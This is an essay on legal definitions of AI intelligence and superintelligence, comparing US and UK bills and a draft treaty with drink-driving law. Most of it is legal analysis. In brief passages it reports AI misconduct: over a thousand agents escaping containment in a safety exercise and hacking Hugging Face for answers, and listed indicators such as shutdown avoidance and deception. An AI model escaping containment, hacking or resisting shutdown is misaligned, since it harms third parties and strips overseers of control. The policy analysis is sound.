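# Measurable definitions of intelligence and capability in AI law and international agreements

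## What a legal definition of intelligence or capability has to settle

A measurable legal definition of intelligence or capability ties a duty or a ban to something a tester can observe and score. Such definitions are now needed in practice because legislators in the United States, and the drafters of at least one proposed treaty, want to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) more powerful than current systems. They mostly describe it by comparison with people. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that performs about as well as people across most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" usually means AI that outperforms them. Few of the texts that use these terms name a test for whether a given system qualifies.

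Suppose a country bans any AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The quoted wording comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by US Congress members Sanders and Casar of the bill they announced in September 2026, and the rest of this example is invented. A company tests its new model on twenty kinds of professional work, from tax advice to circuit design. It gives the model one attempt at each task and no outside tools, compares the results with those of specialists, and finds that the model does better in six of the twenty. The regulator uses the same tasks but lets the model search the web and run code, keeps the best of ten attempts, and compares the results with those of the median adult. It finds that the model does better in seventeen.

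Neither side disputes the other's scores. The company argues that a model which loses to specialists in fourteen fields does not match people. The regulator argues that a model which beats most adults in seventeen plainly does. Running the tests again would not help them, because the words of the ban fit both readings. To produce one answer, the law would have to fix five things:

1. The property it is about. Twenty kinds of professional work may be a fair sample of "cognitive performance", or the drafters may have meant something else, such as the ability to learn a job that is new to the system.
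2. The measure, meaning which tasks count and how a tester scores them.
3. The threshold, the value at which the ban begins. Here that takes two choices: the people who serve as the comparison, and the number of fields that makes a "broad range" (eleven of twenty? seventeen?).
4. The testing procedure, which covers tools, number of attempts, spending and date. In the example, the procedure and the choice of comparison group together make up the whole gap between six and seventeen.
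5. Who decides. The company could certify itself, the regulator could run its own tests, or a court could weigh both, and someone's number has to prevail when the numbers differ.

A legal definition has to settle the tasks, the scoring, the comparison group, the judge and the number of attempts. If it left open only the number of attempts, each side could pick the number that suited it.

### Intelligence, capability and risk

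The first item, the property, does the most to determine how hard the others will be. Intelligence is a general trait that people infer from watching someone solve many unlike problems. Alan Turing avoided that inference. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts how he replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. The paper also describes a dispute that followed a research team's 2023 report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Observers largely agreed about what the model did but continued to disagree about whether it amounted to general intelligence.

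An exact definition of intelligence exists, but it is no help to a court. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score that adds up how well an agent does in every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight. The score is the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ), where V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect in μ and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. No program can compute K in general, so no laboratory can compute the score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore uses it as inspiration and keeps its working definitions deliberately coarse, defining AGI as a system of "roughly median human-level intelligence".

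A capability is narrower than intelligence. It is what an AI system can be shown to do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. For example, "Finds a working attack for half of these 200 software flaws, within eight hours each, with internet access and a budget of $500 per flaw" describes a capability, and a second laboratory can repeat the test to check the result. But the result is specific to that kind of task, so a judge could not use it to assess the model's skill in chemistry.

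Risk depends on the world around a system as well as on the system itself. A model that can help design a pathogen may be less dangerous in a sealed laboratory with ten users than a weaker model that anyone can download. Some drafters still write the harm into the definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond people in cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This states the feared harm precisely, but the only direct test would be the catastrophe itself. A second clause avoids this problem by providing that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the treaty's limits "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence, so an inspector has to establish only the breach.

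### How a number came to stand for drunkenness

That second clause relies on a proxy, a quantity that officials measure in place of the property they are worried about. Drink-driving law has used one for decades, and its history shows the benefits of a proxy and the questions it leaves unsettled.

In *People v. McNeal* (2009), the Supreme Court of California traced how the state came to define drunk driving by a blood alcohol limit. The first statute, in 1913, barred any "intoxicated person" from driving. Legislators later changed this to driving "under the influence", which the courts took to mean that alcohol had appreciably impaired the person's ability to drive as a prudent and sober driver would. Defendants could avoid conviction by raising a doubt about their impairment, whatever their blood alcohol level. In 1969 the legislature added a presumption that a driver with 0.10 percent blood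 alcohol was under the influence unless evidence showed otherwise. In 1981 it made driving at 0.10 percent a crime in itself, with no need to prove impairment, and in 1989 it lowered the limit to 0.08 percent.

California's drunk-driving law now has all five elements. The property is impaired driving. The measure is grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood or per 210 litres of breath, and the threshold is 0.08. The procedure includes a time limit. Under the statute in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), a reading of 0.08 or more within three hours of driving raises a presumption that the driver was over the limit while driving. The decision-maker is a jury.

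The breath test shows how much a legal limit can depend on assumptions in the measurement procedure. Breath machines in California assume that 2,100 millilitres of breath carry as much alcohol as one millilitre of blood, but one expert witness put the range across people at 1,550 to 2,700. For someone at the bottom of that range, a breath reading of 0.10 corresponds to about 0.074 percent in the blood, which is under the limit. For most people, the machine errs the other way and understates blood alcohol. In 1989 the legislature wrote the 2,100 figure into the crime of exceeding the limit, so a driver charged with that crime cannot dispute the conversion. The court held in *McNeal* that a driver charged with the older crime of driving under the influence still can, because on that charge the number is only evidence of impairment. The legal effect of the same reading therefore depends on how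 the legislature defined the crime.

A legal limit on blood alcohol is useful only because blood alcohol tracks impairment. Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Marijuana-Impaired Driving* (Compton 2017), a report to Congress from the US road-safety agency, found that impairment rises and falls fairly closely with alcohol concentration. THC, the main psychoactive substance in marijuana, tracks impairment poorly. Its level in the blood peaks as smoking ends and then falls sharply, so a sample taken hours later, when police usually get one, may show little. But THC also lodges in fatty tissue and seeps back out, and some studies have detected it in blood after 30 days, long after the effects have worn off. The report concluded that a fixed legal limit for THC would not be meaningful. Laboratories can measure THC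 very precisely, but that does not make it a better indicator of impaired driving. Any number proposed for AI also has to track the property it is supposed to measure.

Even a valid proxy sorts some cases wrongly. The 0.08 blood-alcohol limit is over-inclusive because it convicts a driver who tolerates alcohol well and drives safely at 0.09. It is also under-inclusive because it misses an exhausted novice who cannot keep to a lane at 0.06. California softens both errors by keeping the "under the influence" offence for people below the limit and by grading the presumption. Under *Vehicle Code section 23610*, as published by Public.Law, a reading below 0.05 creates a presumption in the driver's favour, and a reading from 0.05 up to 0.08 creates no presumption either way. A limit on the computing power used to train an AI model would make both kinds of error, catching some large, harmless models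 and missing some small, dangerous ones.

### Rules, standards and the edges of words

The two California offences also illustrate a choice every drafter faces, between a rule and a standard. "0.08 percent or more" is a rule, because anyone can know in advance what it forbids. "Under the influence" is a standard, like the duty to take "reasonable care", and its content becomes clear only when a court applies it to a particular case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) treated this as a question of when the law acquires its content and who does the work of supplying it. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to obey and enforce, because each person, and then each judge, has to determine what they require. People are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily find out how it applies to them.

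By that measure, drink-driving is an easy case for a rule. Millions of people drive every day, alcohol does not change from year to year, and the research behind the limit is worth many times what it cost. AI is harder because only a few companies build the most advanced models, each new model differs from the last, and a number that took years to agree on might be out of date by the time it came into force.

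In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described two ways the law can handle that kind of uncertainty. One is the standard of reasonable care, which asks people to weigh the harm they might cause against the burden of preventing it, and lets a court correct them afterwards. Hart argued that no list of precautions would be enough, because "stop, look and listen" is good advice at a road junction but useless where looking would not avert the danger. The other way, which suits the regulation of industries, is for the legislature to state a vague aim, such as a "safe system" of work, have an agency specify what it requires, and withhold penalties until the agency has done so.

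Rules also leave uncertainty, because they are made of words. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is debatable, and whoever decides has to choose because the word "vehicle" does not settle the question. Hart called the plain cases the core and the debatable ones the penumbra. He later described this feature of general terms as "open texture".

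Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought Hart had conceded too little. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits their debate, in which Fuller held that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself. His example was a working army truck that townspeople want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hardly what the park rule is for. An AI law could face a similar case if a government laboratory kept a model well over the threshold sealed off and used it only to test defences. Drafters can write an exception for such a model, but only if they foresee the case.

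Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers will not think of everything. They do not know what combinations of facts the future will bring, and so they have not fully decided what they want. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has not yet considered whether it minds electric toy cars. Both reasons apply with unusual force to a ban on superintelligence, because the park rule starts from cars, which everyone has seen, while no superintelligent system exists yet to serve as an agreed example. A spam filter is clearly not superintelligent, and a system that beat every living person at everything clearly would be, but the disputes will be about models that outdo people at some kinds of work and do worse at others. Drafters cannot describe the machine itself, which is a large part of why they use such general words about how it would compare with people or what it might do to them.

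### What hangs on the definition

The Sanders-Casar bill would attach serious legal consequences to these words. Firms would have to submit plans to a new federal department before developing advanced AI and get its final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive people or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' press release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, adds that the department would supervise the destruction of any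 superintelligence.

These consequences do not all need the same precision. A firm that files a plan it did not owe has lost some staff time, so a legislature can use an over-inclusive trigger for reporting and perhaps for testing. A ban does more harm if its scope is wrong, whether too broad or too narrow. If the penalty is prison, an engineer also needs to know before the training run whether the system will count. Criminal law does sometimes use standards, such as "under the influence", but jurors in a drink-driving case have all met drunk people, and they have no comparable experience with superintelligence.

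## How bills and treaties define superintelligence and general intelligence

A jury trying an engineer under the Sanders-Casar bill would have to apply its definition of superintelligence. The sponsors rewrote that definition between 3 September 2026, when they announced the bill with a one-page summary, and 23 September, when they introduced it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists the bill, now S. 5493 in the Senate, as still in committee, and the Republican majority in Congress makes its passage unlikely. Later legislation may still reuse its wording. Casar also wants a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that he pointed to this bill when an interviewer asked how that ban would work.

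Legal definitions of superintelligence and general intelligence have four parts that a drafter can change separately: the people the system is compared with, the range of tasks, the margin by which the system must outperform those people, and whether the definition covers only what the system can do now or also what it could do after further work.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The summary of 3 September covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Because a system only has to "match" humans, the ban is broader than the bill's title suggests and covers AGI too. A system that did every kind of office work exactly as well as an ordinary office worker would be banned as superintelligence. This was not a remote possibility even then. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent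 AI* reports that on the day of the announcement OpenAI released a model, Astra, that its president thought might qualify as AGI.

The sponsors gave different thresholds in other descriptions of the bill that day. A press release from Sen. Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Sanders wrote on X of "an artificial mind smarter than any human". Years of progress could separate a system that matches the median adult from one that surpasses the most intelligent person alive. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had urged the Senate to create an AI agency, was among those who thought the announced version too broad. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, even for years, but rejects a permanent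 one.

The comparison group is described only as "human", which doesn't specify which people are meant or whether they may use AI. Accountants who use a chatbot may well do better than those who don't, so a system could outperform unaided accountants but not accountants as they now work.

Without the phrase "can easily be modified", a developer could train a superintelligent system, teach it to refuse half its tasks, and present it for inspection as something weaker. But "easily" has no measurable threshold. A frontier laboratory can give a finished model extra training and better tools in a few days, at a cost a university could not afford. Developers also often make the next model by training the current one further, so someone has to decide when an easily modified model counts as a new system.

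The 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defines superintelligence more tightly, as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". This excludes AI that only equals people, and "most" is stricter than "a broad range". The release also has no equivalent of "can easily be modified". It still doesn't specify by how much AI must exceed people, so a system that scored 71 where people scored 70 would qualify.

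According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill's text sets the range as most domains or tasks, and these two measures can give different results. Suppose a panel of experts lists 100 cognitive tasks in ten domains, and 60 of the tasks are in one domain, programming. A model that beats people at every programming task and nothing else would win most of the tasks but only one of the ten domains, so a prosecutor would want to count tasks and the defence would want to count domains.

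Both versions also include a catastrophe clause, which a system can meet without being compared with people. In the summary, the clause covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is much easier than disempowering humanity, and an effective disinformation tool might arguably do it. The later release drops "undermining" and adds the destruction of humanity.

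The tighter definition did little to narrow the ban, because the bill also prohibits systems well short of superintelligence. According to Reason, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another, according to Roll Call, is a system's capacity to modify its own functions. A system can have either capacity and still be worse than people at most things.

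Del Schlangen argues in the Reason piece that the bill would outlaw what frontier laboratories build today, because the sponsors themselves said that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Whether that is right depends on how much of the research a system has to automate. If any part is enough, the ban covers software that developers have used for many years to search for good training settings, and a court would probably try to avoid such an absurd result. If the system has to run the whole process, from choosing a question to training the next model, the ban does not cover today's models, which do a growing share of that work but under human direction. The sponsors' press release would not settle the question, and the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once, without defining it, although Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*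 reports that Casar told reporters the bill targets it.

The bill's most precise term is "advanced" AI, which means systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Work on these systems would stop immediately and could resume only when the new department had its staff and rules. During the pause, an inspector could enforce the law against the largest developers by counting operations. The definition of superintelligence would matter mostly for smaller models and after the pause.

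Drafters cannot rely on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence", which is becoming less stable. In September, President Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because, in his view, "artificial" makes it sound fake. Under that usage, "super intelligence" would include the software in an email spam filter.

### A Senate bill that gives the word less to do

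The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), before the Senate since 2025, also defines artificial superintelligence, but its penalties don't depend on that definition. Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, summarizes the definition as AI that can operate on its own over long periods, performs at a superhuman level across domains, and could modify itself to escape human control. A system that answered any question better than any expert, but acted only when asked, would meet the Sanders-Casar comparison with people but not this definition. Each extra element narrows the term and gives testers one more thing to establish.

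S. 2938 would apply to developers of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A developer that deployed a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

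Under the department's research brief, the programme has to help Congress assess the risk of superintelligence and the risk of people losing oversight of AI. The department has to send Congress recommendations within 360 days and update them every year. Leaving the term "superintelligence" vague does little harm here, because Congress can learn a lot from a report on the subject even without an agreed test for it.

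The bill also lets the Energy Secretary redefine "advanced" by rule in case the number becomes outdated, but the new definition takes effect only if Congress approves it. The whole programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

### Definitions with no human yardstick

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities as they do their jobs (quoted in Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026).

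The definition does not require general ability or mention autonomy. A program that could only break into police and military communications might qualify, even if it could not hold a conversation. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, describes the target in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" that no human can control. But a system that obeyed every order of a hostile government could also seriously damage British security, and the definition fits it equally well.

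In the US bill, a "precursor" is a trait of an AI system, but in the British bill it is a resource or input that could go into making superintelligence. The British government would monitor and restrict these resources and inputs. Officials can look for them before anyone has trained a model, whereas testers can find a trait only in a system that already exists.

The British bill is unlikely to become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading, the first full debate, was due on 13 November 2026. Bills from individual members rarely pass, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

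Representative Brad Sherman of California took another approach in June 2026, with an amendment that extends an existing definition by listing properties. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman 2026) does not name the term it extends. It would insert the words "Such term also includes an artificial intelligence process that may possess" any of four groups of properties at page 1082, line 9 of a text printed for the House Rules Committee. The amendment would also remove a closing quotation mark there, which suggests the definition belongs to language the House bill would write into another statute.

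One group covers threats to the continuity of government and widespread loss of human control over AI, critical infrastructure or essential government functions. The other three groups are "indicator properties" of self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation. Ambition includes misalignment (roughly, an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend), recursive self-improvement, hacking and deception. Self-preservation includes "shutdown avoidance". *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, is about a separate bill but shows the concern behind the list. It contrasts AI as a tool in human hands with AI as a "creature" that has its own objectives.

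Shutdown avoidance is the easiest item to test. A tester can tell a model that it is about to be switched off, give it the means to interfere, and record whether it does. Self-awareness is the hardest to test. One of its indicators is the capacity "to maintain and use an internal model of itself over time", which a robot vacuum cleaner that tracks its own position and battery arguably has. Researchers on machine consciousness use "indicator property" for features that make consciousness more likely without proving it. The words "may possess" weaken the standard further, because a model that nobody has tested may have almost any property.

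The properties on Sherman's list are largely unrelated to how well a system performs. A weak model can resist shutdown in a test, while a model that outperforms every person at every task might comply. The amendment and a comparison with people could therefore each cover systems that the other does not.

### The draft agreement and its limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* was written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Its operative definition of superintelligence is AI able to destroy humanity. The introduction instead describes it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", a much more demanding comparison with people than any in the bills. It defines AGI as AI that performs at human level across all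 cognitive domains.

The point at which the agreement would stop development lies below both. The drafters want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because they expect such a system to produce superintelligence within months or a few years. They therefore needed a trigger that inspectors could apply to a training run before it finished, and they chose the following limits:

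- Training runs above 10^24 operations are prohibited outright.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval, and officials monitor them.
- Runs below 10^22 operations are free of both requirements.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia processor for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

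The chip limit supports the other three. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval requirement fairly easily, but it would be unlikely to complete a prohibited run unnoticed.

The prohibition covers training runs smaller than those behind some existing models. The drafters estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and nobody calls either model superintelligent. People could go on using such models, but a company that secretly trained an equivalent of DeepSeek-R1 would be in breach, and its aim "shall be assumed" to be superintelligence. That assumption would almost certainly be false, but the wording gives the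 company no obvious way to show that it had a harmless purpose. The drafters defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and that the harm from setting the limit too high would be massive.

A fixed limit also weakens over time. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within the 10^24 limit after about 15 months, and below 10^22, where no approval is needed, after about five and a half years. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

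The agreement therefore restricts research as well as training. It would stop research that "advances towards ASI" or that would make the limits harder to verify. Counting operations does not show whether a paper on more efficient training advances towards superintelligence. The agreement partly addresses this problem for monitored training runs by allowing developers to use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. For the research itself, researchers would still need to be told what the ban covers, and enforcement would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with the researchers, of whom the drafters think there are only thousands or tens of thousands.

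### What existing treaty law defines

The drafters in Washington and London both want an international agreement to follow their bills. According to Roll Call, the US bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue one. The obvious existing model is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which governments began signing in September 2024. Its definition of an AI system doesn't specify a level of ability. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which includes both spam filters and the largest language models.

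The convention classifies AI systems by how people use them. Its obligations concern effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it calls on each government to consider whether certain uses warrant a moratorium or a ban. A government could apply these provisions without assessing how intelligent a system is. However, the convention has no category for models that are dangerous before anyone uses them, which are the subject of the superintelligence bills.

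### Comparison, catastrophe or delegation

The definitions differ in almost every part. "Potential" in the last column means that the definition also covers abilities the system has not shown.

| Text | Comparison group | Range | Margin | Actual or potential ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September | "human" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | None: a match is enough | Potential, if modification is easy |
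| Sanders-Casar release of 23 September, in the Orlando Advocate | "human" | "most domains" | Any excess | Actual |
| S. 2938, as summarised by Congress Docket | People, by implication | "across domains" | Superhuman, by an unstated amount | Potential, for self-modification |
| UK bill, as quoted by Mondaq | None | Power over human authorities | "serious damage" to UK security | Potential ("can cause") |
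| Sherman amendment | None | Four groups of threats and properties | Any one is enough | Potential ("may possess") |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | People, by implication | Cognitive performance | Enough to destroy humanity | Potential ("could") |

Testers can give the same tasks to a model and a group of people and compare the results. But a firm learns how its model compares only after training it, and under the Sanders-Casar bill, developing a model that meets the definition is already a crime. The comparison is also an imprecise measure of danger, since a system could outperform most people at tax law, translation and musical composition without threatening anyone.

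The catastrophe clauses address the danger directly, but they require courts to predict what a system could do. Whether a system could overthrow a government depends on the government as much as on the system. The same model might be able to disable a country's power grid in March but not in June, after the utilities had repaired their software. Under the British wording, it would then stop being a superintelligence even though the model had not changed. An international agreement also could not adopt damage to the security of the United Kingdom as its test. If each country substituted its own name, one system could be legal in a well-defended state and banned in its neighbour.

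A law or agreement can delegate part of its definition to a body that can revise it. S. 2938 lets the Energy Secretary change one number, subject to a veto by Congress. The draft agreement lets its parties change the thresholds after it takes effect, under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The Sanders-Casar bill delegates the safety rules for advanced AI to a new department with expert advisers, but fixes the definition of superintelligence in the statute. Legislators have good reason to set that definition themselves, since it helps determine a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and they normally decide what is a crime, but this makes the vaguest term in the bill the hardest to update.

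Delegation works best when the legislature has told the experts what to measure. An agency that can lower a limit from 10^26 to 10^25 operations still needs to know which systems the limit is meant to cover, and the term "superintelligence" does not specify them.

For now, compute thresholds would decide most cases, and they differ by a factor of a hundred. Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. S. 2938 would not regulate the run, because it falls short of 10^26. The Sanders-Casar bill would halt it until the new department was ready. The draft agreement would forbid it and presume that the company was trying to build superintelligence.

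## Why a definition without an agreed test leaves cases undecided

Compute thresholds give three different answers about that training run, but each answer is definite. The word "superintelligence" may give no answer about a finished model even when everyone accepts the test results. Indeterminacy is the name for this condition: informed people who agree on the facts still cannot say whether a legal term applies. The argument that a ban on superintelligence suffers from it can start from the wording that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September:

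1. A legal term applies to a system only if some fact settles that it does.
2. "Human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks" does not fix which tasks, which people or what margin, and nothing outside those words fixes them either.
3. Reasonable ways of fixing them give opposite answers about the same system.
4. So the term does not decide that system's case.

The argument needs one small qualification: the fact that settles a case must be one a court could discover. Without it, some philosophers would object that vague words already have exact boundaries. *Vagueness* (Timothy Williamson, 1994) argues that these boundaries exist but nobody can know them, so that some definite number of grains turns a pile into a heap. "Superintelligence" could have a boundary of the same kind, but a jury could not use it.

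The claim that nothing outside the words fixes their meaning is easier to attack, because courts routinely look outside the words. They read sponsors' statements, though in this case those statements set different thresholds on the same day. They also ask what a law is for. A judge who read the ban as a safety measure might give hacking more weight than poetry. That would narrow the list of tasks but would not show how much better than people a system must be, or which people it must outperform. For technical terms, courts often turn to expert usage, so a statute can use the word "benzene" and rely on chemists for its meaning.

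### What experts mean by the word

*US AI Policy Whiplash* (Nair, 2026) cites the journal *Science* for the finding that experts cannot agree on what "superintelligence" means, and for a description of the definition as "hypothetical and unfalsifiable". This account is second-hand. A definition can be hypothetical and still be clear. For example, a treaty could ban bombs above 200 megatons, and everyone would understand it even though nobody has ever built one. The serious complaint is that the definition is unfalsifiable, which drafters could fix by stating which test result would show that a system is not superintelligent.

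Published definitions of superintelligence differ. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London describes a superintelligent system as one that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever is predictable. He led a team that tested leading models against this idea, and some newer models did worse than older ones. A regulator using the test could rank a model below its predecessor even if the newer one did better at most office work.

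"Human-level" is no more settled. In February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, answered yes, with the subtitle "The evidence is clear". The same month, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) called AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form and asked whether humans are truly general. By April, Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) was reporting a forecast by Anthropic's Amodei that human-level AI was a couple of years away, alongside sceptics who thought it might take centuries. So within about three months, people with access to much the same evidence placed human-level AI in the past, in the near future and possibly centuries away. Some of that gap is ordinary disagreement about forecasts, but disagreement over whether AI has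 already reached human level isn't about the future, so it must come from different definitions.

More research may not produce agreement on what intelligence means. Complexity Digest's *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024) reprints part of an essay from *Science* by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who found that many AI practitioners view intelligence very differently from people who study it in humans and animals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* borrows an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who thought that certain words, mostly from politics, art and morality, both describe and praise. Competent speakers keep disputing what such words mean, however much evidence they share. "Intelligence" has at least some of those features.

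### One model under twelve readings

Whether reasonable readings of a definition give opposite answers depends on the model. Today's frontier models are strong at some tasks and weak at others. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has compared Claude's coding with that of the company's top engineers. Nautilus reports that a 23-year-old amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) notes that AI systems still struggle to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably. In 2025, researchers gave models a battery of psychological tests and found severe weakness in storing long-term memories.

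The scores below, out of 100, are invented but follow that profile. "Tools" means web search and the ability to run code. In the last column, a thousand copies of the model use the tools, pool their notes and vote on an answer.

| Kind of work | Median adult | Median expert | Model alone | Model with tools | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5 | 70 | 80 | 95 | 98 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 65 | 85 | 95 | 98 |
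| Legal drafting | 15 | 75 | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| Reading everyday scenes | 90 | 95 | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Learning an unfamiliar job in a week | 60 | 80 | 30 | 45 | 65 |
| Average | 36 | 77 | 67 | 79 | 89 |

If the law uses the average score and compares the model with the median adult, the ban covers the model with or without tools. Compared with the median expert, the model scores ten points lower without tools and two points higher with them, so the ban covers it only with tools.

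Now suppose the model has to match people in every kind of work. The median adult beats it at reading scenes and at learning a job, with or without tools. A thousand copies of the model beat the adult in all five kinds of work but still lose to the experts in two. In total, the model is illegal under six of the twelve readings. The even split comes from the numbers chosen here, but any model that beats adults on average and trails experts at something will be illegal under some readings and legal under others.

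A judge would not have to give all twelve readings equal weight. "A broad range" hardly means everything, so the every-task readings are weak. Dropping them leaves six, and the model is legal under only one, which compares the model alone with the median expert. The result is the same if the judge counts the fields in which the model comes out ahead, as the later wording about "most domains" suggests. A developer's lawyers would argue for that one exception, and it is a sensible reading, so good interpretation narrows the dispute without ending it.

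The Sanders-Casar summary refers to "an artificial intelligence system", but it is unclear whether a thousand cooperating copies are one system or a thousand. This question has already come up outside the courtroom. Axios reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The physicist Max Tegmark told CBS News that a cluster of AIs together smarter than all 8 billion people "would certainly count" as superintelligence.

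In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones similarly checked one claim against six positions in the literature. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definition based on task performance supported it. Three others did not, one required evidence about workers replaced by AI, and one does not treat AGI as a yes-or-no question. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may be out of date, though the disagreement between the definitions does not depend on the date.

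### Strange intelligence and the missing scale

The averages in the table also depend on weighting all five kinds of work equally. If reading everyday scenes counts double, on the grounds that most jobs need it, the model with tools scores 78 and the median expert 80. The same test results then put the model two points behind instead of two points ahead.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that no neutral set of weights exists for measuring it, because there are enormously many possible goals and environments and no authoritative way to sort them into types or decide how much each should count. One formula could put a system at intelligence level 3.56, and another, about equally plausible, could put it at a quite different level. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities in patterns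 people are not used to. It is superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and it makes odd mistakes even in its strongest fields.

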